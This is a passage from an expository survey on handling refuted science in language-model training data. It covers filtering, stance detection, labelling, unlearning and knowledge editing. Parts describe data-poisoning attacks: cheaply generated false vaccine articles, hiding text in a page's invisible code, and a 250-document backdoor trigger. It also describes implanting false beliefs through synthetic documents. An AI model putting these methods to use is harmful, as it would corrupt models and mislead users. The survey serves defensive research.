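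Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. If OLMo wrote that people use only ten per cent of their brains, the tool would probably return both pages that repeat the myth and pages that debunk it, since both contain the sentence. The tool can also miss the source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code after changing the names of the variables. The tool did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but far worse on snippets longer than 15, because every new name broke the match. It would probably also miss a phrenology manual that a model had paraphrased.

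### Detecting a writer's stance

A phrenology manual, a history of phrenology and an article debunking it all mention Gall, faculties and bumps on the skull, but they differ in stance, the position a writer takes towards a claim. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes stance detection as a task of its own and a step in automatic fact-checking. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) distinguishes stance from sentiment, the emotional tone of a text. A phrenologist who complains about Gall's critics writes in a negative tone but supports the theory, so a program that measures tone would misclassify his stance.

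Burnham compares three ways to detect stance: training a classifier on labelled examples, using an entailment model, and asking a general language model. An entailment model takes a document and a statement such as "The author believes that the skull reveals character" and returns whether the document implies the statement. Whichever method a developer uses, someone first has to list the refuted claims. *PseudoBench* made this easier by excluding frontier hypotheses and open empirical disputes. A corpus filter could do the same, but it would leave disputed claims untouched.

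A long debunking article may quote two pages of a manual before rebutting them. If the corpus builder has split the article into pieces, the piece with the quotation looks just like part of a manual.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) is the closest work to stance detection on old books. Arnett, Jones and colleagues looked for prejudice and violence in the historical collections of Common Corpus, but did not test whether claims were true. They scored each passage from 0 to 3 on five subjects, one of which was race and national origin. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively gets 0, one that clearly expresses prejudice without aggression gets 2, and one that promotes the superiority of one group over another gets 3. The same vocabulary can therefore receive any score, depending on how the writer uses it.

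Toxicity filters made for web pages had failed on historical texts. One that Arnett and colleagues tried tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters, and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". In one set of old newspapers, an insult on a widely used list of banned words always referred to a dog or another animal. Arnett and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1, score 2 million passages in nine languages, and used about 640,000 of them to train a small classifier called Celadon.

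Celadon gave the same race score as Llama for 95.1 per cent of test passages, but about 93 per cent of the training passages scored 0 for race, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. When the researchers weighted the result to allow for this, accuracy fell to 73.4 per cent. Llama's scores may also be wrong, since the team compared them with human scores on only a handful of passages. Scores also varied with the model used as judge. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often than the others and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low.

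A language model used to judge scientific claims may also accept false ones as true. For example, a judge built on any of the four models that Omiye's team tested could have passed a page that repeated the false claim about skin thickness.

### Checking claims against a database

A knowledge graph avoids this problem by storing accepted facts as links between terms, for example between vitamin B1 deficiency and beri-beri. Alber, Yang and colleagues used one in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025; summarised by AHRQ PSNet). According to TechSpot, their program recognises medical terms in a model's answer and compares the phrases with a validated graph. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, reports that the program caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in a simulation.

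That test used models' answers, not a corpus. Old books contain many claims that the graph does not cover, such as phrenology's claims about an "organ of amativeness", which modern medicine does not recognize. The program could ignore such claims and miss phrenology, or flag them and also flag a good deal of sound new research. It would also have to handle denials correctly, because "vaccines do not cause autism" contains the same two medical terms as "vaccines cause autism".

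Some text misleads without containing a checkable error. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts inflated the number of people arrested for arson. When they varied the wording and the number separately, the misleading wording led models to assert arrests even when the number stayed at the uninflated figure of 24. A program that checked only the figure would not have caught those posts.

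### Why most finds would be false alarms

Even an accurate classifier runs into trouble when its target is rare. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the target, and equals

π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*],

where π is the share of documents that assert refuted science, *r* is the recall (the share of those that the classifier finds) and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of all other documents that it wrongly flags).

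Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1 million, assert refuted science. These figures are invented, because nobody has counted. A classifier with 90 per cent recall finds 900,000 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9.99 million of the other 999 million documents. Its precision is then about 8 per cent (900,000 of 10.89 million flagged documents), with about eleven false alarms for every correct find. For half the flagged documents to be correct finds, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent.

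Deleting all 10.89 million flagged documents would shrink the corpus by only 1.1 per cent, which would do little harm if the false positives were a random sample. But the classifier is most likely to wrongly flag histories of phrenology, articles that debunk it and papers that test it. A search for Lamarckism would probably also catch recent research on the chemical marks that some organisms pass to their offspring. A developer would need to measure the false-positive rate separately on text that discusses refuted theories without supporting them, because overall precision and the size of the loss are poor measures of the damage.

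A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower program reviews the 10.89 million flagged documents with the same error rates as the first. If the two programs' errors are independent, 810,000 correct finds and about 100,000 false alarms remain, so precision rises to 89 per cent and recall falls to 81 per cent. That assumption is optimistic, because both programs could easily misclassify a debunking article that contains long quotations.

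Checking in two stages also saves a lot of computing. Arnett and colleagues report that on one Nvidia H100 chip, Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to score 100,000 passages, and Celadon took 5. At those speeds, if the documents were as short as those passages, Llama would need almost four years on one chip to score the billion documents. Celadon could score them in 35 days, and Llama could then review the flagged documents in just over two weeks.

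### How little false text is enough to matter

In the invented corpus, a filter with 90 per cent recall leaves 100,000 documents that assert refuted science. Data-poisoning experiments, in which researchers deliberately plant text in training data, give some idea of whether so few documents could still affect a model.

Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with false text about vaccines from 2,000 articles they had generated for five dollars. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that this increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The remaining documents in the invented corpus would be about 0.01 per cent of the total, ten times the share Alber and colleagues replaced, although they would cover many theories instead of one subject.

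This is one of the few experiments on training text to use claims that medicine has rejected. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, and TechSpot reports that prompt changes and further instruction training did not undo the damage. NYU Langone adds that an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's invisible code, where human visitors would not see them but they might end up in a training dataset.

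*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That number probably does not apply to false theories such as phrenology, so a bigger corpus may still dilute them. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which nothing else in the corpus contradicted, whereas a claim about skulls competes with every page that rejects it. Alber's experiment is the better guide because its false claims about vaccines had to compete with accurate ones.

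*Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's training on statements that each have a true and a false version. It varies the share of false versions, for example from 10 to 100 per cent, and tracks which version the model prefers as training goes on. Researchers could use the same design with statements about a real discredited theory, such as the ether theory, to measure how much false text it takes to change the preference of a model that has already learned modern physics.

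### Deleting a whole subject

Deletion clearly works when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon, which is sound science rather than refuted science. They used Llama 3.3 to list technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. One version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training documents. For the last stage of training they also tried a gentler version, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

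They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On one version of the test, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to learning the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million relevant tokens.

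A developer could use the same method to make a model ignorant of phrenology, but ignorance is a different goal from sound answers. Under the mixture account of pretraining, a model's answer depends on the balance between text that supports a theory and text that rejects it. If a filter deletes a share *a* of the supporting text and a share *b* of the rejecting text, it multiplies the odds of support by

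(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

If a word list deletes 90 per cent of both the text supporting phrenology and the text criticising it, the ratio of support to criticism stays the same. A model trained on what remains can provide less information about phrenology but may be just as likely to endorse it. A filter that recognises stance, and deletes 90 per cent of the support but only 10 per cent of the criticism, divides the ratio by nine. Real models also generalise from related text, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a filter based on vocabulary could remove a lot of text without making a model much less likely to endorse discredited science.

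Quality filters do not solve the problem either. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public corpora that differed in date, sources or filtering. Their quality filter kept text that resembled Wikipedia, books and selected websites. It improved the models' scores on most tasks but made them produce more toxic (insulting, profane or threatening) text. Books had some of the best writing in the corpus but were also the most toxic source. The experiments did not test how the filter handles refuted science, but such a filter would presumably keep a well-written Victorian treatise on the races of man.

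### Changing the balance or the text

A developer who cannot reliably identify the text supporting a discredited theory could add criticism of it instead. Multiplying the criticism of phrenology by nine has the same effect on the odds as deleting eight ninths of the support, and a mistake does less harm because no text is lost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared the two approaches for text about AI systems. Adding documents that described AI behaving well produced most of the improvement. Also deleting other AI-related text brought only marginal gains, which shrank further after post-training, and the researchers judged that these gains did not justify the complexity of filtering. It is unclear whether the same is true of scientific claims, since describing good behaviour is not quite like refuting a claim.

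Giving a source less weight, as Kandpal's team did with their Library of Congress books, has a similar effect without requiring new text. But reducing the weight of a whole library also reduces the weight of Flourens and of Michelson and Morley.

Another option is to rewrite the text. Arnett and colleagues add up a passage's five scores. If the total is 7 or more, Llama 3.1 reviews the passage and rewrites it without the prejudice. If the total is 4 to 6, or if the passage scores 3 on a single subject and 0 on the rest, Llama writes a content warning. All other passages stay as they are.

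These rules are lenient towards race science written in a calm style. A treatise that plainly ranks the races in measured prose might score 2 for race, and if it shows no other prejudice it passes unchanged. One that openly argues that one race is superior would score 3 and get a warning, but would not be rewritten. The warnings are meant to give cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons, so a warning on Samuel Morton's work might call his ranking offensive without mentioning that the evidence contradicts it. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve as much of the historical record as possible. They did not train a language model on the treated text, so its effect is unknown.

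Rewriting also creates a new kind of false text, because Llama is instructed to stay close to the original style and word choice. A rewritten chapter of Morton could sound as if it came from 1839 while expressing views he never held, and a model trained on it would learn a false history of science.

It may not remove much knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues tried the reverse procedure, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the sensitive biology papers with errors. They hoped these errors would make a filtered model even more resistant to the real information, but training on the rewritten papers often raised its scores on the subject. They suspect that the papers still familiarised the model with the field's concepts, which helped it guess. They also think that the errors, invented separately for each document, did not form a coherent false belief. That fits Krestnikov's results on consistent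 and random errors, and suggests that a coherent theory such as phrenology may be harder to remove than scattered mistakes.

### The case against deletion

The main argument for keeping refuted science is that a model may need to have learned a theory in order to recognise and rebut it. The evidence comes from research on toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognising it and at answering questions on a range of subjects. If a chatbot's users already believe in phrenology, being able to recognise the theory may be more useful than never having learned it.

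Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter copies of OLMo on the same clean web text, plus between 0 and 25 per cent from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried to make the models less toxic using methods that included a prompt asking for respectful answers, steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

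| Training text | No correction | Prompt | Weak steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 32.12 | 36.30 | 38.86 |
| 10 per cent from 4chan | 49.50 | 29.07 | 16.25 | 27.45 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than separate directions in its internal activity, so a rare concept shares its direction with others. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, and a developer can suppress it with less effect on other concepts. In support of this, a simple classifier could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of the clean model.

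Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the text was toxic, and less well when more of it was. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.63 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. These results come from small models trained on no more than about 26 billion tokens.

It is unclear whether including some phrenology in a corpus would help in the same way. Abuse is usually recognisable from its wording, but a sentence about the ether can look exactly like sound physics, so a model might learn the concept "nineteenth-century optics" but not the concept "refuted". The earlier work on truthful and untruthful personas suggests that models represent reliability to some extent, but no one appears to have varied the amount of refuted science in a corpus and then tested how easy the model was to correct.

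To reconcile these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that deletion works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its corpus, but fails for propensities, general tendencies such as rudeness that need no special knowledge. Refuted science involves both. Gall's map of the mental organs is precise knowledge, and a model that never read it could not reproduce it. Readiness to accept a confident claim about skulls and character is more like a propensity, and deleting phrenology manuals might leave it intact. If this is right, deletion would make a model worse at describing phrenology but not much better at rejecting a new version of the same idea.

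Retrieval further weakens the case for deletion. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it successfully. A model trained without any material on phrenology could likewise repeat claims from an old manual it found online, and would not have learned the criticisms of them. For medical tools that look up documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved page as a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

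Historians have a separate reason to want the texts kept, because a model trained without nineteenth-century science would probably be a poor assistant for anyone who studies it. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on text from before or after the period of their training data, that further training did not make up the loss, and that the loss was greater in larger models. The web snapshots they used were only a few years apart. A developer could instead supply old books through retrieval, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous biology, with access limited to trusted users. But historians often ask about the assumptions of a period, which are harder to look up than a particular fact.

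Today's consensus can also be wrong. A filter built in 1940 to remove refuted geology would probably have deleted continental drift. The harm is limited because the developer can restore deleted texts when training the next model, but people may use the existing model for years without being able to see what it omits. The risk is greatest for claims that a field rejected recently or never tested thoroughly, and very small for phrenology.

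*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that, with enough computation and a limited supply of text, models trained on Common Crawl perform best when the text is not filtered. Developers sometimes defend filters on the ground that bad text wastes training, but these results suggest that well-funded developers cannot assume that deleting refuted science will make a model more capable. The experiments measured general performance, not truthfulness, so they do not show that refuted science is harmless.

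### Keeping the text with a label

Labeling refuted science in a corpus might limit its harm while keeping it useful. If every phrenology manual began with a line giving its date and scientific standing, a model could learn what phrenologists believed without learning that modern writers believe it.

Labels can change what a model learns. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining, then dropped the addresses near the end so that the model would also work without them. Models reached the same performance up to 33 per cent faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt afterwards also reduced harmful output. Li and colleagues tested labels that stated in words whether each text was toxic, with no extra 4chan text. On one test, the score of a model trained on clean text fell from 41.40 to 18.99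 when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. On a second test, it fell from 31.15 to 30.09.

Models can also learn which named sources are more reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on text in which two made-up news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. Other descriptions, with no outlet named, matched one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer, even when that outlet was right only 75 per cent of the time. Like the tagged statements in the Krasheninnikov experiments, these were artificial facts in a small amount of training text.

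Labeling a false claim is useful only if the model doesn't believe the claim when the label is absent. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), in which researchers trained a model on text covering 1,025 facts, including the false one that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. Each document followed a tag that stated the fact. The researchers excluded the tag from the loss, so the model learned to use it but not to produce it. They tried three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the parameters. With the tag in the prompt, the model accepted the false fact within 64 steps at all three rates. Without the tag, its belief stayed at the untrained level at the lowest rate, but it believed the false fact at the two higher rates.

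Labeling a false claim can keep a model from adopting it, but sometimes fails, and the outcome may depend on a technical setting unrelated to science. These tags were also unusually informative because each one stated the claim in full. A tag such as "Published in 1840" gives much less information about which statements to distrust.

Labelling may work especially poorly for short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with or without labels showing which set of rules had produced each text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the rules from a short, unlabelled prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer. If this carries over to ordinary language, a model trained on labelled manuals might handle a long Victorian passage well but be worse at inferring what kind of source should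 answer "Does the shape of the skull reveal character?" Post-training might fix this, although the research on web-address labels did not examine how such labels interact with post-training.

A label could also include the correction. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes giving models practice in rejecting false claims during later fine-tuning. These claims would make up 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens, and each would be marked as false and paired with accurate information. The method requires a checked correction for every claim, so it suits a few hundred common myths better than the contents of a library.

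The best kind of label depends on what a corpus builder can easily find out. Web addresses are easy to keep, but Richard Lynn's tables appeared in respectable journals, so their addresses would make them look reliable. Dates are available for about two thirds of the Harvard volumes, but an 1887 textbook on the ether would have the same date label as the experiment that counted against it. A label for scientific standing would separate the two, but someone would have to judge the standing of each claim and revise the label when scientific opinion changes. The label would also have to apply to passages rather than whole books, since most of the ether textbook's material on lenses is still correct.

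Retracted papers are easier to identify than most discredited science because journals have already withdrawn them, and they usually have a unique identifier that a program can match against the Retraction Watch database. This matching needs no stance detector and produces almost no false alarms. Corpus builders could attach the retraction notice to the paper, which would preserve the reason for the withdrawal. They could repeat the match before training each new model to catch later retractions. They would still need to search separately for news stories and citing papers that repeat the withdrawn finding.

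## Unlearning and editing a refuted theory after training

If a finished model produces text endorsing phrenology, its developer can no longer filter the training data, and retraining from scratch would be slow and expensive. Two groups of methods change the finished model instead. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if certain text had not been in its training data, and knowledge editing is meant to replace one stored fact with another. Researchers developed these methods mainly for private data, copyrighted books, dangerous knowledge and outdated facts, which are easier to target than a refuted theory.

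### Knowledge, endorsement and willingness to argue

A model can contain knowledge of a theory, present it as true, or argue for it on request, and removing one of these may leave the others in place.

| Target | Sample request | Successful result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Where did Gall put the organ for murder? | The model can't answer |
| Endorsement | Does the shape of the skull reveal character? | It answers no and explains why |
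| Willingness to argue | Write a brochure telling employers that head readings identify honest staff | It declines, or writes an accurate brochure |

Removing a model's knowledge of phrenology, like deleting the text before training, would make the model less useful to historians without guaranteeing a good answer about whether skull shape reveals character. Most users only need the model to stop endorsing the theory. The hardest rule to set is when the model should be willing to argue for it, since a novelist may have a good reason to want a convincing phrenologist.

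In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) define the ideal result of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on its original corpus without *Y*, the text to be forgotten. For phrenology, as with filtering, the result depends largely on whether *Y* is all text about the theory or only the text that supports it. If *Y* is only the supporting text, the ideal model has learned about phrenology from historians and critics, so it can describe the theory and will probably reject it.

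A model can seem to have forgotten something when it is only withholding it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes answers from a Llama 2 model whose parameters were unchanged and which was only prompted to act as if it did not know the Harry Potter books. Given a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device, it replied, "I'm afraid I've never heard of such a thing, Hermione."

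### What to forget and what to keep

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

For phrenology, the forget set would include supportive passages from old manuals and questions with phrenological answers, such as what a large organ of destructiveness means for a child's future. It would need to cover uses of the theory, such as choosing servants or ranking races. It would also need the standard excuses for failed predictions, such as the claim that some other organ had counteracted the murderer's bump on a gentle person.

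The retain set would have to protect a lot of true knowledge closely related to phrenology. For example, different parts of the brain do different jobs, damage to the frontal lobes can change someone's personality, and an unusual skull shape in a baby can mean that the bones have fused too early. The set would also have to protect the history, including Gall's lectures and Flourens's attack on them. The forget and retain sets would share many words, because phrenologists took terms such as "organ" and "faculty" from ordinary language. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a test for this kind of "boundary" knowledge to the usual checks.

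### Training in reverse

Pretraining makes the text of the corpus more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, makes the forget set less probable, and developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* gives the combined objective, which training minimises, as

(average of log *p* over the forget set) + λ × (average of −log *p* over the retain set),

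where *p* is the probability of an answer given its question, and λ sets how much weight retention gets. The first term has no lower limit, because log *p* keeps falling as *p* approaches zero. Training that runs for too long can therefore ruin the model.

Eldan and Russinovich describe two more problems with penalising unwanted answers. When Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is", penalising "Harry" as the next word mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". And if the model completes a sentence about Harry's best friends with "Ron", making that answer less likely just makes "Hermione" more likely. Similarly, penalising "above the ear" as the location of destructiveness could damage the model's ability to use ordinary English about ears, or make another phrenological answer more likely.

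Negative preference optimisation, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces the pressure as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. If *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the method multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β).

This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 0.1, falls to about 0.22 by the time the whole answer is a billion times less likely than it was at the start. This decline slows collapse but doesn't rule it out.

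Eldan and Russinovich trained the model towards replacement words instead. They first trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further on the Harry Potter books, which made words from the books even more likely. For each possible next token, they then calculated

generic score = *v* − α × max(0, *v*′ − *v*),

where *v* is the original model's score for the token, *v*′ is the copy's score and α is 5. They also had GPT-4 suggest substitutes for about 1,500 names and phrases, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and used the original model's predictions on the substituted text. Finally, they trained the model to give these generic predictions when it read the real books.

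The formula could suppress a phrenological term but leave the theory in place. In an invented example, the text is "The bump above his ear revealed his", and the original model scores "destructiveness" at 8 and "temper" at 6. A copy trained further on phrenology manuals scores them at 10 and 6. The formula subtracts five times the increase from each original score, which lowers "destructiveness" to 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 and leaves "temper" at 6. The model therefore learns to write that the bump revealed his temper.

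Eldan and Russinovich's method for making a model forget the Harry Potter books took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while most scores on general tests fell by two percentage points or less. However, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) found that the model still answered some questions about the books correctly, including which spell summons objects. Eldan and Russinovich warned that non-fiction would be harder to unlearn, because it has fewer distinctive names and often conveys ideas. They also expected the model to forget some text about the books, such as the Wikipedia article, unless developers trained it on that text again. A model that unlearned phrenology this way would likewise forget refutations of it.

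### Disrupting internal activity

Representation misdirection works on the model's internal activity while it reads. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It minimises

(average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over the forget set) + α × (average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over the retain set).

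Here *h* is the activity at one layer of the model, *h*₀ is its value before unlearning, *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* is a constant and α is the weight on retention. After unlearning, text like the forget set produces activity that later layers can't use, while other text produces roughly the same activity as before. In the original tests, one model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64 to 31 per cent (guessing scores 25), and its general knowledge score fell by about one point.

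Unlearning that disrupts a model whenever a topic comes up is a sensible way to hide dangerous biology, but it would be a poor way to deal with phrenology. An article debunking phrenology uses much the same vocabulary as a phrenology manual, so it could trigger the same disruption. If a user pasted in a page of Gall and asked what was wrong with it, the model might give a worse answer than it did before unlearning.

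### How well models forget

It is hard to check whether a model has reached the ideal, because nobody can afford to retrain a large model for comparison. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, got around this by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all the authors, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20. They also trained comparison models without those authors. For each question, they calculated a truth ratio, which is

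average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer,

after adjusting for length. An unlearned model should have the same spread of ratios as the comparison model. None of the four methods they tried was effective, and forgetting the chosen authors tended to damage what the models had learned about the rest.

Maini and colleagues also question what it would mean for a model to forget a president or a superhero, who appears throughout its training text. Phrenology appears throughout that text too, while an obscure retracted paper is more like one of the authors they invented.

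In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues released MUSE, which tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether, after unlearning, a model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an outsider could tell the model was trained on it. It also measures how useful the model remains, including after large or repeated removals.

Good scores on such tests may be unreliable evidence that a model has lost knowledge. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that WMDP results can change when the answer options are reordered. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that people can often recover knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. It cites work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, who concluded that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

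Unlearning has seriously failed if people can still recover knowledge about weapons from the model, but this matters much less for phrenology, since anyone can read the manuals in a library. The greater risk is that a company's later fine-tuning unintentionally makes the model endorse phrenology again, much as fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking economics answers led it to support claims about race and IQ.

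### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing usually represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and changes the object. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, first finds where the model stores the fact. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in", the researchers add random noise to the subject until the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original internal activity one place at a time to find where doing so brings back "Seattle".

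ROME treats a block of parameters *W* at that place as a lookup table that maps a key *k*, representing the subject, to a value representing what the model associates with that subject. The method finds a new value *v*\* that makes the desired answer likely, then changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v*\* while altering the values for other keys as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, spreads thousands of such edits over several layers.

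According to *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a good edit should work for both the original question and rewordings of it, without changing other knowledge. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that editing methods perform poorly over long series of updates.

An edit changes the object of a stored fact and leaves the subject and relation alone. Some of phrenology's claims fit this format. For example, a developer could change the location of language from below the eye to the areas that Broca and Wernicke found. But the organ of amativeness has no correct location because it doesn't exist, and an edit can't easily express that.

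### Training on a corrected account

A developer can also train the model further on documents that present the corrected view, using the ordinary pretraining loss. The best evidence on this method comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which used it to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). For each false fact, a language model wrote about 40,000 varied documents that assumed it was true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages before training. They compared the results with those from a recent editing method and from prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

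They measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's repair budget. The second is whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and the third is whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements.

Editing did badly. The researchers split each false account into single-sentence edits, which often changed one consequence of the implanted fact and left the others unchanged. Prompts worked well in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the implanted fact when another model argued against it. Training on documents usually succeeded on all three measures, and letting the model reason for longer made little difference. A stricter test of the model's internal activity could still distinguish most of the implanted facts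 from true ones.

The method was weakest for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A correction to phrenology should be easier to implant than a false law of gravity, because it agrees with most of what the model has already learned. This is an inference, since Slocum and colleagues mainly tested false facts, and only isolated ones. Their gravity example also suggests that a corrected model could be inconsistent. It might reject phrenology when asked about it, then include head measurements in a design for a hiring program. A developer would need to test the model on tasks like this as well as on direct questions.

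Such training can have side effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that training a model on documents about one false fact made it worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Training on accurate documents may not have this effect. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that control beliefs in Llama 3 stayed largely stable compared with other categories of belief.

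### Why a theory is harder to remove than a fact

Phrenologists argued that skulls reveal character because the brain has separate mental organs, larger organs are more powerful, and the skull follows their shape. A model that lost this conclusion but kept the premises could deduce it again. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a benchmark, Eval-DU, that tests whether a model can deduce a removed fact from what it retains.

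Part of Gall's argument is still sound neuroscience, so a developer shouldn't remove all of its premises. Correcting only the claims about organ size and skull shape would do less damage. Parker Jones's brain scans are direct evidence against the skull-shape claim, and documents explaining the scans would give the model an explanation of why Gall's conclusion is wrong.

*AnyEdit* (2025) finds that most editing methods rely on changing the model's internal activity at a single token and become less effective as the text to be changed gets longer.

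The closest test of removing a way of explaining things used political narratives. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to make four models, each with roughly 12 billion parameters, stop supporting two narratives: that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. They collected model answers that supported the narratives, and used gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation to make those answers less likely. All the training examples were answers to direct questions, but the tests also used indirect ones.

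| Type of question | Equivalent for phrenology | Fall in support for NATO narrative | Fall in support for Taiwan narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Why does the skull reveal character? | 74% | 77% |
| Attributed to others | Some writers claim that the skull reveals character. What is their reasoning? | 66% | 68% |
| Comparison | Compare skull shape and upbringing as explanations of character | 70% | 58% |

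The effect therefore carried over to indirect questions, though unevenly. These figures are for the best version from each training run. Earlier versions had often barely changed, and later ones tended to give empty or repetitive answers. Even in the chosen versions, 8 to 14 per cent of answers about NATO were unusable. The researchers chose these versions partly by their scores on some of the same questions, and an imperfect program classified the answers, so the true effect may be smaller.

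Some models began to give opposing explanations, although nobody had trained them to. Makovska and Fletcher suggest that the models had already learned these explanations but that the dominant narrative had crowded them out. If the same happened with phrenology, suppressing a model's support for it could bring out criticisms learned in pretraining. But the replacement answers were sometimes barely grammatical, and a developer would get better ones by training on good corrections.

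### An attempt to unlearn retracted claims

No study appears to have unlearned phrenology, the ether or any other complete discredited theory. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* comes closest. In one of its experiments, researchers tried to remove 141 claims made in 91 retracted papers. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each. The researchers divided the questions into two sets with different wording, trained models to forget the answers to one set and tested them on both. If a claim had been removed, scores should have fallen on both sets.

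| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 3, gradient ascent with retain set | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3, before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent with retain set | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3, negative preference optimisation with retain set | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

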